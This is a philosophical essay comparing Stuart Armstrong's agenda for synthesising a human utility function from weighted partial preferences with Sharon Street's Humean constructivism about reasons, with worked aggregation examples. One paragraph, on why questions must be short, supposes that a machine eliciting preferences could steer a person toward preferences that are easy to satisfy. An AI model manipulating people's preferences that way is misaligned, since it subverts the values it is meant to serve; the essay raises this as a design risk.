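# Building a utility function from partial preferences, compared with Sharon Street's Humean constructivism

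## Two proposals for constructing a person's values

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda for working out what a person wants in a form that a machine could act on. He proposed to collect a very large number of small preferences from the person's own thinking, weight each by its strength, adjust the weights according to what the person thinks of their own preferences, and combine everything into a single utility function. Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, works on the older problem of what it is for someone to have a reason to do something. She answers that a person's reasons are whatever follows from that person's own evaluative standpoint, which consists of all the judgments the person makes about what counts in favour of what. She calls this position Humean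 constructivism. It belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what evaluative claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true.

Both start from what one particular person already values, and neither relies on a further list of true values to check the result against.

### Utility functions and constructed values

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each complete way the world might go, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Suppose someone would rather spend a week by the sea than a week in the mountains, and would prefer either to a week at work. The numbers 10, 8 and 0 represent that ordering, and 3, 2 and 1 do so equally well. If the function must also represent the strength of preferences, the gaps between the numbers matter. With 10, 8 and 0, the preference for the mountains over work is four times as strong as the preference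 for the sea over the mountains. The zero point and the unit are still conventions, as they are for temperature, so adding the same constant to every number, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change what the function represents.

This is a thin description of a person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that a utility function records that one option is preferable to another, but not why. Using a single function to sum up someone's value judgments also presupposes that all their values are commensurable (enough of one always makes up for a loss of another) and that they have a settled comparison between any two options. Many people have none between, say, a career and a friendship. Armstrong concedes that human preferences are very far from being utility functions, but he wants one anyway, mainly for stability. An agent that can modify itself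 is less likely to drift away from a utility function than from a looser bundle of preferences. He also expects human preferences to settle into some fixed form before long, and he would rather choose a decent form now than leave it to a random walk. Utility functions are also easier to transfer between agents or situations.

A question in Plato's *Euthyphro* illustrates the difference between constructing a value and discovering one: do the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or is it pious because they love it? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* follows Street in asking the question without the gods: do people value things because the things are valuable, or are the things valuable because people value them? Realists give the first answer, so they think a person who gets values right has discovered something that already existed. Constructivists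 give the second. John Rawls, whose work on justice began the modern discussion, held that there are no facts about justice apart from the procedure by which free and equal people would agree on its principles.

People can be wrong about constructed facts. Humans invented the rules of chess, but a player can still be mistaken about whether a position is checkmate. Street's theory must allow for roughly this kind of mistake, because otherwise a person's reasons would be whatever that person currently thinks they are.

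### Why watching people is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way for a machine to work out what someone wants by watching what they do. The machine infers the reward function, a numerical score for situations and actions, that the person's behaviour seems to serve. But people make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer both what the person wants and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that observing behaviour is not enough to tell these apart.

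They write π for the person's policy, the complete rule for what the person does in every situation, and R for the reward function. A planner p takes a reward function and turns it into behaviour, including any biases. A candidate explanation of the person is any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some such pair. The proof takes one line, because one can always define a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. More data would not help, because they already assume that the observer has perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment.

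A woman who orders tea every morning may want tea and be good at getting what she wants. She may loathe tea and reliably choose whatever she likes least. Or she may want nothing and order tea automatically. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise these explanations as a planner that maximises a reward for exactly what the person does, a planner that minimises the negative of that reward, and an indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. All three predict exactly the same behaviour.

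Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. The three odd stories about the tea are nearly that simple, because each adds only a line or two to a description of the behaviour. A sensible account of the woman, which separates her real tastes from her real biases, contains more information than her behaviour does and so takes a longer program. Simplicity also gives no grounds for choosing between a person's values and their exact reverse. If the pair (p, R) fits, then so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, because the two minus signs cancel. Both pairs take programs of about the same length.

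Armstrong and Mindermann describe these simplicity results as semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language and one could design a language in which the sensible account is shortest. But designing a language for that purpose would mean putting in by hand the judgment that simplicity was supposed to supply. The practical stakes are high because, by a theorem they borrow from Everitt and colleagues, whatever a machine does, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

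They conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions", premises about the person's rewards or planning that it cannot learn by observing behaviour. They compare this to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

### From partial preferences to U_H

Armstrong's agenda starts with an assumption of this sort. He stipulates that a person's preferences are found in their mental models, the small imagined scenes in which people compare how things might go. A partial preference is a preference inside such a model between two situations that differ in only one respect. Examples are preferring to be rich rather than poor, and preferring to avoid an alley for fear of a mugging. Armstrong acknowledges that nothing in the universe forces anyone to accept this definition. The definition avoids the impossibility result because that result concerns only what can be learned from behaviour,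 while mental models are facts about what goes on in a person's head.

The rest of the agenda describes how to turn this material into one function, which Armstrong writes U_H, for a human H at a given time. The person has never considered most of their partial preferences, so the procedure has to elicit them with short hypothetical questions that don't lead to a long chain of reasoning. Each preference has a weight, which is its strength relative to the person's other partial preferences. Next, the procedure groups similar preferences and extends them beyond the situations they came from, so that the fear of a mugging might become an aversion to violence and theft in any possible world. It then puts the extended preferences on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights, fitting a single function to comparisons that will often conflict.

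People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how much they should count, such as a wish to be more generous. A meta-preference normally raises or lowers the weights of the preferences it concerns. But some people have views about the synthesis itself, such as wanting simple principles to count for more, and Armstrong lets these change how the synthesis proceeds. Finally, he lets the designers check the result against a few broad requirements, chiefly that it should not be a disaster.

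Armstrong describes his method as constructive from the beginning and "based on a small number of arbitrary choices". One is the rule for combining preferences. He simply adds most of them together, but might use a different rule for preferences about the sort of person one is, which he thinks are more fragile. Another is how much weight a meta-preference needs before it seriously alters the method. He hopes that such choices will not matter much and that any reasonable version will avoid terrible outcomes. He wants U_H to be adequate rather than elegant, because a designer pursuing elegance might sacrifice real preferences to get it. When one reader remarked that this approach leaves no "actual preferences" for the machine to check itself against, Armstrong answered that this was one reason he spoke of synthesising U_H rather than learning it.

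He estimated a chance of somewhat over 10 percent that the agenda could lead to a safe artificial intelligence, and a 95 percent chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches.

### The agenda after 2019

Armstrong presented the agenda as a first public draft with many gaps in its implementation. A reader soon raised one of them. Many people value the existence of positive conscious experience, but extending that preference to every possible world requires determining which physical systems are conscious, and nobody knows how to do that. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do it.

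His later work concentrates on this difficulty. By the time Filan (2022) interviewed him for the AI safety podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong had left Oxford for the firm Aligned AI and was using the term concept extrapolation. In *Concept extrapolation key posts*, an April 2022 guide to the series, he defines this as taking a concept, feature or goal that has a meaning in a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. The general situation may be so extreme that the original concept hardly makes sense there, as when someone has to define human beings in terms of quantum fields. This definition covers one stage of the 2019 agenda, the extension of partial preferences beyond familiar situations, but not weights or meta-preferences. Concept extrapolation therefore looks more like a continuation of that stage than a new version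 of the whole agenda. Armstrong has also posted a two-part "theory of change" for what he calls value generalisation, with one part on the theory and one on putting it into practice.

There seems to be no direct successor to the agenda from 2025 or 2026, and nobody appears to have carried out the full synthesis on a real person, but related work has continued. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) addresses the problem of generalising values and attributes part of it to the habit of treating a human reward function and a human utility function as the same thing. On this account, inverse reinforcement learning recovers a person's preferences but not the rewards that helped to produce them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) is further from Armstrong's concerns but bears on his choice of output. It describes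 cases in which a machine has trouble learning a single layered utility function from preference data, even when the person is fully rational, and proposes a list of utility functions in strict order of priority instead. Armstrong's U_H, by contrast, is one function in which enough of one thing can usually outweigh another.

### Street's constructivism about reasons

Street is explaining what it is for something to be a reason, not trying to build anything. On her 2008 definition, which Andrea Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a fact X is a reason for an agent A to do Y if the judgment that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of A's other judgments about reasons". Being a reason consists in nothing more than this, so the scrutiny does not detect reasons that exist on other grounds.

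These judgments are normative judgments, in which a person takes something to be a reason for doing something. Selim Berker notes in the seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) that Street refuses to class them as ordinary beliefs because she thinks they motivate by their nature. Suppose an employer takes an applicant's accent to be a reason not to hire him, but also judges that only ability to do the work should count in hiring, and much else in her outlook supports this second judgment. Her judgment about the accent does not survive scrutiny, so it is mistaken by her own standards. The standards of scrutiny come from what it is to make a normative judgment. For instance, anyone who takes herself to have conclusive reason to pursue an end thereby has some reason to take the necessary means.

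Street separates her view from what she calls restricted constructivism, which builds one class of normative truths out of others. In the standard example, Rawls derives principles of justice from what people would agree to, but he has already described those people as free and equal and in search of fair terms of cooperation. He leaves open why those starting points carry authority, so a realist could accept everything he says. Street's thoroughgoing constructivism applies to every reason a person has and assumes no privileged set of values. It constructs reasons only from the person's normative judgments and the formal requirements that hold between them. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, therefore rejects the usual description of constructivism as a matter of procedures in favor of a "practical standpoint characterization", on which normative truths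 are those that follow from within the point of view of someone who values things.

Some critics doubt that Street's account is purely formal. Berker objects to the last step. It may be a conceptual truth that a traveller has a reason to board a plane from her own point of view, but concluding that she *has* the reason requires adding that a person's own point of view determines what reasons she has, and he regards that as a substantive normative claim. In *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, Greif (2025) likewise argues that Street cannot do without substantive normative assumptions, and that her position is a kind of relativism rather than a new option in metaethics. If they are right, Street's account rests on a normative assumption, as Armstrong's does, though he acknowledges his and she denies having one.

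Thoroughgoing constructivists disagree about whether valuing anything at all commits a person to any particular value. Christine Korsgaard, the leading Kantian constructivist, argues that whoever values anything must value humanity, and that everyone therefore has moral reasons, whatever they initially care about. Street, a Humean, thinks the formal demands limit what a person's reasons can be, but that the content of those reasons depends on the values the person happens to start with. She holds that human beings largely share reasons because they share a nature and circumstances that might have been different. Her test case is an ideally coherent Caligula, who values torturing others for fun above everything else. On Street's view, he has conclusive reason to torture. Many philosophers consider this a serious objection to the theory.

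According to Guardo, Street later made one exception, holding that constructivism itself follows from every possible standpoint because her evolutionary argument against realism should persuade any valuer who thinks it through. Guardo replies that the argument relies on standards of evidence that a sufficiently strange believer might not share. Since Street also treats reasons for belief as dependent on the believer's standpoint, such a believer would have no reason to accept the argument. The objection seems sound, but it does not affect her account of ordinary practical reasons.

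This Humean version resembles Armstrong's agenda. Both let the result depend on the person's contingent starting point, and neither corrects it by an outside standard of value, apart from the designers' safeguards in Armstrong's case. No published work seems to compare the two, so any connection has to be inferred from what each has written separately. The resemblance could easily mislead, because Street describes what makes a judgment about reasons true, while Armstrong describes a series of operations that ends in a ranking of possible worlds. Even if a machine carried out those operations perfectly, we would still need to settle whether it had computed what Street says a person's reasons consist in, come close to it by another route, or produced something else from the same starting point.

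## The raw material: partial preferences and normative judgments

Armstrong and Street both start from attitudes the person already has. People have cravings, phobias, plans, principles and half-formed likings, so each account needs a rule about which of these to use. The two rules often agree, but they differ over attitudes that a person has without endorsing them, such as a fear of flying in someone who wishes she weren't afraid.

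### What a partial preference is

Someone who thinks "I wish I was rich" imagines having more money and changes nothing else in the picture. The preference is partial because the person considers only a few of the variables that describe the world. It doesn't settle whether being rich and lonely would be better than being poor with friends. Armstrong also gives the example of thinking that something embarrassing is much worse if there are witnesses. He allows rankings of several situations too, because one can rebuild them from pairwise comparisons. For example, someone might most want to see a superhero film with Alan, settle for Beth and want to avoid Carol.

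Armstrong's first formal version described each world as a pair (y, z), where y is the feature the person has in mind and z is everything else. A partial preference picked out two values of the feature, y₊ and y₋, and ranked (y₊, z) above (y₋, z) for any fixed z. This could not express the thought that the more people smile, the better the world is, which ranks a whole series of worlds. In a later toy model, he represented a partial preference as a preorder, a relation ≤ in which every world is at least as good as itself, and in which w₁ ≤ w₂ and w₂ ≤ w₃ together imply w₁ ≤ w₃. If w(n, v) is a world where n people smile and v describes everything else, the preference about smiles gives w(n, v) ≤ w(m, v) whenever n ≤ m. It does not compare worlds with different values of v. Armstrong has since replaced this version too, and he regards the best way to represent mental models as an empirical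 question.

Such preferences can leave large gaps. One reader imagined a person who thinks that more social connection is better once everyone's basic needs are met, and also that someone in extreme poverty is better off in a country with a good safety net. Neither preference compares the comfortable worlds with the poor ones. Armstrong answered that the person will also think extreme poverty is worse than having all needs met. Nearly everyone surely does think this, but the procedure then depends on finding the preferences that connect the others, including ones too obvious to mention.

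In the toy model, the weight belongs to the partial preference as a whole, and each step within it counts equally. Another reader asked about an extremely weak preference between two worlds that differ in the position of one atom. Armstrong said he would treat this as a separate partial preference with a very low weight.

A person's partial preferences can be about themselves, such as wanting to be an honourable friend, as well as about the world. They can also be about the past, because the situations they compare may include history. Armstrong does not separate moral preferences from other kinds unless the person does.

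### Finding preferences in a brain

Armstrong stipulates that preferences are in mental models, so two people who behave identically can have different preferences. One woman might order tea because she likes it, and another because she loathes it and always picks what she likes least. Their preferences differ because they imagine the tea differently. Armstrong notes that this conflicts with some versions of functionalism, the family of views that define mental states by what they do.

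Speech and choices are evidence about preferences, but they can mislead. People lie about what they want, and inferring what they want from their choices assumes they are rational, which they often aren't. A designer could add a correction for each known problem, but a machine with only a list of corrections couldn't handle a new problem. A machine with a definition of a preference can treat a lie as a mismatch between what someone says and their mental model, and it has some basis for recognising other mismatches. It can also rely on what people say in situations where they are likely to be honest.

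The machine still has to work out what a mental model is about. The thought "I wish I was rich" occurs in a network of neurons, none of which is labelled "I" or "rich". This is the symbol grounding problem, which asks how a symbol inside a mind or machine comes to stand for something outside it. Armstrong proposes to settle it by prediction. If knowing the state of some internal variable helps to predict how much money the person has, the variable probably stands for wealth. This method risks overfitting. An observer who can define internal variables in any way will always find some contrived combination that happens to track what they are looking for, so the method must restrict which variables are eligible.

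Each symbol also has what Armstrong calls a web of connotations, the other concepts that vary with it in ordinary experience. "Natural", on a food label, suggests "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting", although it means none of these. Armstrong thinks a rough grounding is good enough for partial preferences because they mostly concern ordinary life, where closely correlated symbols refer to nearly the same things. The approximation becomes less safe when the synthesis extends those preferences to unfamiliar worlds.

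One reader of the agenda doubted that the preferences are in the brain at all, arguing that a human being is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only relative to some simplified model of that cluster. U_H would then belong to the machine's model of the person. This seems at least partly right, since someone has to choose which internal variables to look for, and different choices could produce different lists of preferences. Armstrong's normative assumption would then be the first of several. Street does not face this difficulty in the same form, because she can explain what a person's reasons consist in without explaining how to detect that person's judgments.

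### Why the questions are short

At any moment a person has one mental model in mind, perhaps with a few more in the background. Observing the person for a few minutes or hours would reveal more, but far too few to build a utility function. Asking questions can fill the gap, but a question can also direct someone's thinking or create a preference where there was none, and longer exchanges can create more extreme preferences. The risk is greatest when the questioner is a machine that will later maximise the utility function it is working out, because it would have an incentive to steer the person towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong thinks there are ways to remove this incentive, but he still wants the questions to influence the person as little as possible.

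Armstrong therefore defines a person's basic preferences as those that one-step hypotheticals bring out. "Imagine that you and your family are in space" qualifies because the person can picture it immediately, but a long description of life on the spaceship does not, because the description itself might persuade them. The answer should also come from a single mental model. If a question starts a long chain of reasoning, Armstrong calls the resulting preference composite and separates it from the simple ones.

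Some preferences are conditional. For example, a person might want to prefer whatever they hear a convincing argument for. If the procedure accepted this preference, it would have to present the arguments, which would make the restriction on long questions useless. Armstrong accepts conditional preferences only when a short, unmanipulative stream of information can meet their conditions. Wanting to eat something different from what one has eaten so far this week is one such preference.

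The restriction has a drawback that Armstrong's reasons for it do not remove. Some people discover what they care about only after long thought, and a short question will get their first reaction. His procedure has to recover what that reaction leaves out from their meta-preferences, such as a wish to act on considered views.

### What Street starts from

Constructivists agree that evaluative truths depend on evaluative attitudes, but they disagree about which ones. *What is Constructivism?* (Sebo 2009) lists intuitions, desires, preferences, plans and choices among the options. On Sebo's account, Rawls uses considered moral judgments, Korsgaard uses reflective endorsement, and Street uses "takings-to-be-a-reason".

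Street uses a wider category when she argues against realism. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she counts as evaluative attitudes judgments about reasons, desires, approval and disapproval, and unreflective tendencies to experience one thing as counting in favour of another. Her 2008 definition of a reason mentions only the person's judgments about reasons. So a desire is an evaluative attitude in the wide sense, but it does not by itself belong to the standpoint from which scrutiny proceeds. For example, a man on a diet may want a third slice of cake without taking anything about the cake to be a reason to eat it.

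Mitchell (2023), in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, a doctoral thesis defending Humean constructivism, describes the raw materials as the agent's evaluations together with any non-normative facts that bear on them. For example, someone's judgment that she has reason to protect her health gives her a reason to avoid a particular dish only in combination with facts, such as that the dish contains peanuts and she is allergic to them.

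Armstrong and Street both tell evolutionary stories about where such attitudes come from. Armstrong offers his as inspiration and says it isn't accurate. In it, evolution first produced creatures that had no preferences and acted purely on instinct, like newly hatched turtles that crawl towards the light because the sea used to be brighter than the land. Preferences came with the ability to plan, since a planner needs a model of its surroundings and some way to rank the results. Some planners later became able to model themselves and one another, and humans then added norms and preferences about their own preferences.

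In Street's account, which she labels speculative, motivation came long before judgment. A bird feels a pull towards feeding its young, and a chimpanzee may experience a threat to its offspring as demanding a response. Street calls these "proto" forms of evaluative judgment. Full-fledged judgment requires language and the ability to step back from a tendency and question it. People often endorse their basic tendencies, but they can also disavow and fight them.

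Neither account discounts an attitude because evolution produced it. Street argues that people have no way of sorting true judgments from false ones that is free of evolutionary influence, because they can only examine some of their judgments by relying on others. Armstrong likewise gives the machine no independent list of worthy preferences. But he includes whatever ranks outcomes in a person's mental models, while Street's definition requires the person to take something to be a reason. An attitude that shapes how someone imagines a situation, but that they reject when they think about it, is a partial preference in Armstrong's sense but may not be a normative judgment in Street's.

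### The fear of flying

Armstrong calls such attitudes aliefs, automatic responses that resemble beliefs but can contradict what the person believes. Someone standing on a glass floor may know that it is solid and still tremble. He suggests treating aliefs as subconscious partial preferences. Many cause no trouble. For example, people who instinctively fear touching a fire are glad to have the fear. He finds it trickier when someone fears flying but does not want to.

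Suppose a woman's daughter lives on another continent. The woman knows flying is safe, but she dreads it and wishes she didn't. A few short questions would show that she prefers being on the ground to being in the air, all else equal, and seeing her daughter to not seeing her. Both are partial preferences, and each gets a weight. The questions would also show that she would rather not mind flying, which is a meta-preference. The synthesis includes her fear along with everything else, and the meta-preference later reduces the fear's weight.

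Whether Street's account admits the fear depends on what sort of state it is. The answers here are inferences from her definitions. If the fear is only a feeling with an urge attached, it is not a judgment about reasons, so it is not part of the woman's evaluative standpoint. If she experiences the flight as calling for her to stay at home, she has the kind of unreflective tendency that Street calls a proto judgment. But she has reflected on the tendency and disavowed it, and nothing in the 2008 definition indicates that a disavowed tendency still counts. Or she may take the danger of flying to be a reason to stay at home, whatever she says. Street allows for unconscious judgments, so this one would belong to the woman's standpoint. It would then have to survive scrutiny, and it probably wouldn't, given what she knows about the danger.

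These possibilities are hard to tell apart. Street says that normative judgments motivate by their nature, but so do phobias, so the woman's fear keeping her at home doesn't show that she judges anything. Her choices for other people might be better evidence. If she happily books flights for her husband and son, she probably doesn't think the danger is a reason to avoid flying, but perhaps she does if she finds excuses to send them by train. In the ordinary version of the case, she thinks the fear is silly and treats it as an obstacle, and Street's definition then seems to exclude the fear.

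The woman's fear still affects what she has reason to do, because she presumably also judges that hours of terror are a reason against doing something. Given that judgment, the fact that flying will terrify her gives her a reason to avoid the flight or to ask her doctor for a sedative.

The two treatments will often lead to the same recommendation, but they can differ if a harmless pill would remove the woman's fear for good. On Street's account, once she has taken the pill, the fear gives her no reason to avoid flying. But U_H is a synthesis of her preferences at a particular time, before the pill. If the machine interprets the fear as a preference for not being in the air, and her meta-preference has reduced its weight without eliminating it, U_H will still rank a calm journey by ship slightly above an otherwise identical journey by plane. If the machine interprets it as a preference for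 not being terrified, the pill satisfies the preference and this difference in ranking disappears. The result therefore depends on grounding, which is how the machine interprets what her mental model is about.

Street's treatment seems better here, since few people in the woman's position would want their future to reflect a phobia they no longer had. Armstrong's has an advantage in other cases. A man brought up to think painting is frivolous may dismiss his own longing to paint. A procedure that dropped every attitude he disowned would lose the longing, while Armstrong's keeps it at a reduced weight. Street's account could recover it only if, at some level, he judged painting worthwhile.

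Armstrong also mentions fairground rides, on which people want to feel some fear but not be crippled by it. A ride that felt perfectly safe would be dull. A partial preference with a moderate weight can represent this half-endorsed fear without much trouble. Street's account would need to separate the attitudes, so that the thrill is a reason to get on the ride and the apparent danger is no reason to stay off it.

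### Judgments held and answers given

The possibility of unconscious judgments raises the question of what Street means by a judgment. In *Applications in Metaethics*, Berker complains that the word is ambiguous in three ways. It can refer to the act of judging or the content judged to be true, and to a mental state or an utterance. It can also refer to something occurrent, which is happening in the mind now, or something dispositional, which the person is ready to think or do when the occasion arises. He says that Street's inattention to the difference between act and content makes her work "maddeningly difficult" to interpret.

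Street seems to need both senses. A person's standpoint has to consist of judgments the person actually makes, or every possible claim about reasons would belong to everyone's standpoint. But the claim being assessed can be one the person has never considered, because people can have reasons they don't know about. This suggests that the inputs are acts of judging and the outputs are contents. Weights fit only the inputs, because how strongly someone holds a view is a fact about the act of judging, and two people can hold the same view with different strengths.

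The ambiguity between mental states and utterances matters less. Street includes unconscious judgments, which nobody utters, so she must mean mental states. Armstrong does too, since he treats speech as evidence of them. Berker also thinks she would do better to call normative judgments an unusual type of belief. If they are not beliefs, she has to deny either that they can amount to knowledge or that knowing something involves believing it. Armstrong doesn't have this problem, because nobody expects a preference to be knowledge.

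The distinction between occurrent and dispositional judgments matters most for one-step hypotheticals. A man who has always thought that promises bind him still thinks so while he is choosing a sandwich. If someone asks him about promises, his answer expresses a judgment he already held. He may also have a quick answer to whether conscious plants would deserve protection, one of the stranger questions Armstrong would include. But if he has never thought about plants in this way, he may be forming the judgment as he speaks, in which case he was disposed to reach it but did not already hold it.

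Armstrong counts both answers, though he gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations. Street's definition refers to the person's other judgments about reasons, which most naturally means those the person already holds, consciously or not. On that reading, she starts with much less than Armstrong does, but she can derive more from it, because on her account people have whatever reasons follow from their existing judgments and the facts, even in cases they have never thought about. The man's views about animals, together with the fact that these plants can suffer, might settle the matter whatever his quick answer was. Street's method can therefore give a different result from Armstrong's, because it works out what the man is already committed to instead of asking him.

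Armstrong also wants people to answer from a state of mind as close as possible to their ordinary one. Mitchell proposes almost the opposite. He would use only the evaluations a person holds during peak experiences, such as feeling boundless love for all conscious creatures while watching the sun rise from the top of Kilimanjaro. Both proposals need some reason to trust one state of mind over another. Sebo notes that constructivists have trouble specifying ideal conditions for judgment without presupposing values such as knowledge or consistency. Armstrong can admit to a presupposition here, because he has already said that his method contains some. He prefers ordinary states because he worries about manipulation. Many people share that worry, but the preference is still a judgment about which of a person's attitudes to trust.

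### Comparisons and reasons

The two accounts record different things about the same thought. When a man avoids an alley because he fears being mugged, his partial preference is to stay out of it, and that preference has a certain strength. His normative judgment is that the risk of being mugged is a reason for him to stay out.

If a police officer stood at each end of the alley and the man no longer risked being mugged, the fact he took to be a reason would be gone, and so would the reason. We can't tell from the bare comparison between entering the alley and staying out whether he would still mind. Armstrong doesn't want to rely on that comparison alone either, since he means to extend the preference to other situations. To extend it into an aversion to violence rather than to narrow streets, the machine needs information about what the man feared. That information is close to the content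 of the normative judgment, and the machine has to recover it from the man's mental model and its connotations.

Street's form of judgment leaves out strength. If the man also thinks that the alley is the quickest way home, he has a reason to take it and a reason to avoid it, and the two judgments alone do not determine which reason matters more. When judgments conflict, Street also considers how strongly he holds them and how central they are to his outlook.

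Some preferences fit Armstrong's form much more easily than Street's. A man may hope that his father, who died far away, did not suffer. That is a comparison between two possible histories, and Armstrong's situations can include history. But Berker reports in *Applications in Metaethics* that Street equates valuing something with judging that one has reason to promote it, an assumption he calls controversial. The man can no longer promote a painless death for his father. Street could perhaps say that he takes a painless death to be a reason for relief, if reasons to feel something count as well as reasons to act.

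## Combining weighted preferences into a utility function

The machine must now combine a large number of weighted partial preferences into a single number for every outcome. In his agenda, Armstrong proposed putting the preferences on a common scale and adding them. Later in 2019 he found a counterexample and replaced addition with another rule. Street's definition of a reason has no corresponding step, because it tests one judgment at a time against the others and does not require a total.

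### Adding the preferences up

The additive method turns each partial preference into a separate utility function. The preferred outcome gets ½, the less preferred one gets −½, and all other outcomes get 0. The method then multiplies each function by the weight of its preference and adds the results.

Armstrong gives the counterexample in *Toy model piece #5* (2019). It has five outcomes, which could be ways to spend a Saturday evening: a concert (A), dinner with friends (B), a film (C), a lecture (D) and a run (E). The person prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E, each with a weight of 1. A wins two comparisons, so it scores ½ + ½ = 1. B wins three and loses one, so it also scores 1. C scores −1, and D and E score −½ each. The concert and the dinner therefore tie, although the person compared them directly and prefers the concert. If the person also prefers the dinner to a night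 in (F), the dinner's score rises to 1½, which is higher than the concert's.

The machine could try to fix this by asking the person to compare the concert with the lecture and the run. But the person may have no single mental model in which to compare them, and may just reason that A beats B and B beats D. The answer would then be a composite preference rather than a simple one.

Addition also gets the strength of preferences wrong. If the person had only the preferences for A over B and B over C, addition would place A and C one unit apart. Including the preference for A over C doubles the distance to two. But the other two preferences already imply this one, so including it shouldn't move A and C further apart.

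The fault comes from the uneven number of comparisons. Addition resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) generalises the Borda count to data with missing comparisons, using a method very close to the one Armstrong adopted. When someone has compared every pair of outcomes, with equal weights, adding and the newer method produce the same ranking. When comparisons are missing, adding in effect treats each missing one as a tie. Nobody has compared more than a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of worlds, so adding would always expose U_H to this error.

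### Choosing the function with the least energy

Armstrong's replacement treats each preference as a request for a gap. If someone prefers H to G with weight w, and no other preference mentions either outcome, then U(H) − U(G) should equal w. Usually the requests interfere with one another and no function can grant them all, so the machine looks for the function that comes closest overall. Armstrong measures how far a function U falls short by its energy:

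E(U) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (1/nᵢ) × Σ [wᵢ(Ûᵢ(H) − Ûᵢ(G)) − (U(H) − U(G))]²

The inner sum covers every pair of outcomes for which preference i ranks H above G. Ûᵢ is that preference's own small utility function, which places the two outcomes of a simple comparison one unit apart. Multiplying the difference in Ûᵢ between H and G by wᵢ gives the target gap, and U(H) − U(G) is the actual gap. The formula squares the discrepancy between them, so a large discrepancy adds much more to the total than several small ones. Dividing by nᵢ, the number of pairs in the preference, gives an average, so that a preference about a long series of worlds, such as "the more people smile, the better", does not count for more just because it contains more pairs. The formula then multiplies this average by the weight wᵢ and adds up the results for all the preferences.

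The Saturday example can be solved by hand. Only differences matter, so B can be set to 0. D appears in one preference, which asks for it to be 1 below B, so D = −1, and likewise E = −1. This leaves A and C. If their utilities are a and c, the remaining energy is

(1 − a)² + (1 + c)² + (1 − a + c)²

where the terms come from A over B, B over C and A over C respectively. At the minimum, a small change in either a or c makes no difference, which gives two equations: 2 − 2a + c = 0 and 2 − a + 2c = 0. Their solution is a = ⅔ and c = −⅔.

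| Outcome | Addition, shifted so that B = 0 | Least energy |
|---|---|---|
| A (concert) | 0 | ⅔ |
| B (dinner) | 0 | 0 |
| C (film) | −2 | −⅔ |
| D (lecture) | −1½ | −1 |
| E (run) | −1½ | −1 |

The concert now ranks above the dinner. A and C are 4/3 apart, a compromise between the gap of 2 implied by the two smaller steps and the gap of 1 specified by the direct preference. Each of the three gaps differs from its target by 1/3. Including the night in would put F at −1 and leave the other values unchanged.

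The two methods also disagree about the film and the lecture, which the person never compared. Least energy puts the film higher because the modest preference for A over C keeps C fairly close to A, and no similar preference does this for D. This ranking probably does not follow from the person's own standpoint in Street's sense, since someone could hold all five preferences and still prefer the lecture to the film. We get the ranking only by treating the strengths as exact quantities and sharing out the mismatch between them, and Street's formal requirements include no rule for sharing out a mismatch. U_H can therefore contain comparisons that the person's judgments do not commit them to.

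Armstrong later worked through a larger case, an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. The robot prefers a cube in the right bin to a cube in the wrong bin with weight 20. It also prefers the right bin to the floor, and the floor to the wrong bin, with weight 12 each. The last two weights imply a gap of 24 between the right and wrong bins, but the direct comparison implies 20. With the floor at 0, minimizing the energy gives the right bin a utility of 10.46 and the wrong bin −10.46, a gap of 20.92. For eggs, where each weight is 3 lower, the utilities are 8.60 and −8.60.

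### One weight with two jobs

The weight wᵢ occurs twice in the formula. Inside the brackets, it determines how much better one outcome should be than another. Outside them, it determines how much it matters that U reflects this difference accurately. Armstrong thinks a single number can represent both quantities for human beings, because someone who only just prefers H to G thinks H is hardly better and also doesn't much mind which is ranked higher. He accepts that the two quantities could differ in other agents.

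The outer weight limits the influence of weak preferences. Suppose we consider only A, B and C, with A preferred to B and B to C at weight 1, and A preferred to C at a weight near 0. The target gap for that last preference is then also near 0. If every comparison counted equally, it would shrink the gap between A and C from 2 units to about ⅔, although the person barely holds it. With the outer weight, a preference has less influence the weaker it is, so the gap stays close to 2.

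But strengthening the preference for A over C can bring A and C closer together. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.6 reduces the gap between them from 1.68 to 1.24, because the formula gives more influence to a preference that still specifies a smaller gap than the other two imply. The gap widens again only above a weight of about 0.62. These figures are calculated from Armstrong's formula and are not examples he gives. The effect matters because his procedure later adjusts weights to respect people's meta-preferences, so a person who wanted to care more about the difference between A and C could end up with a U_H in which that difference is smaller.

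Even in human beings, the size of the gap between two options probably also doesn't correspond to how strongly a person holds the preference. A mother may be certain that neither of her two children's happiness is more important than the other's. She wants a gap of exactly zero and cares a great deal about it. A weight of zero represents the gap but omits her conviction, so any stray preference could push one child ahead. A man who half believes that eating meat is a terrible wrong has a large gap in mind but holds the view tentatively, so a single number must understate the wrong or overstate his confidence.

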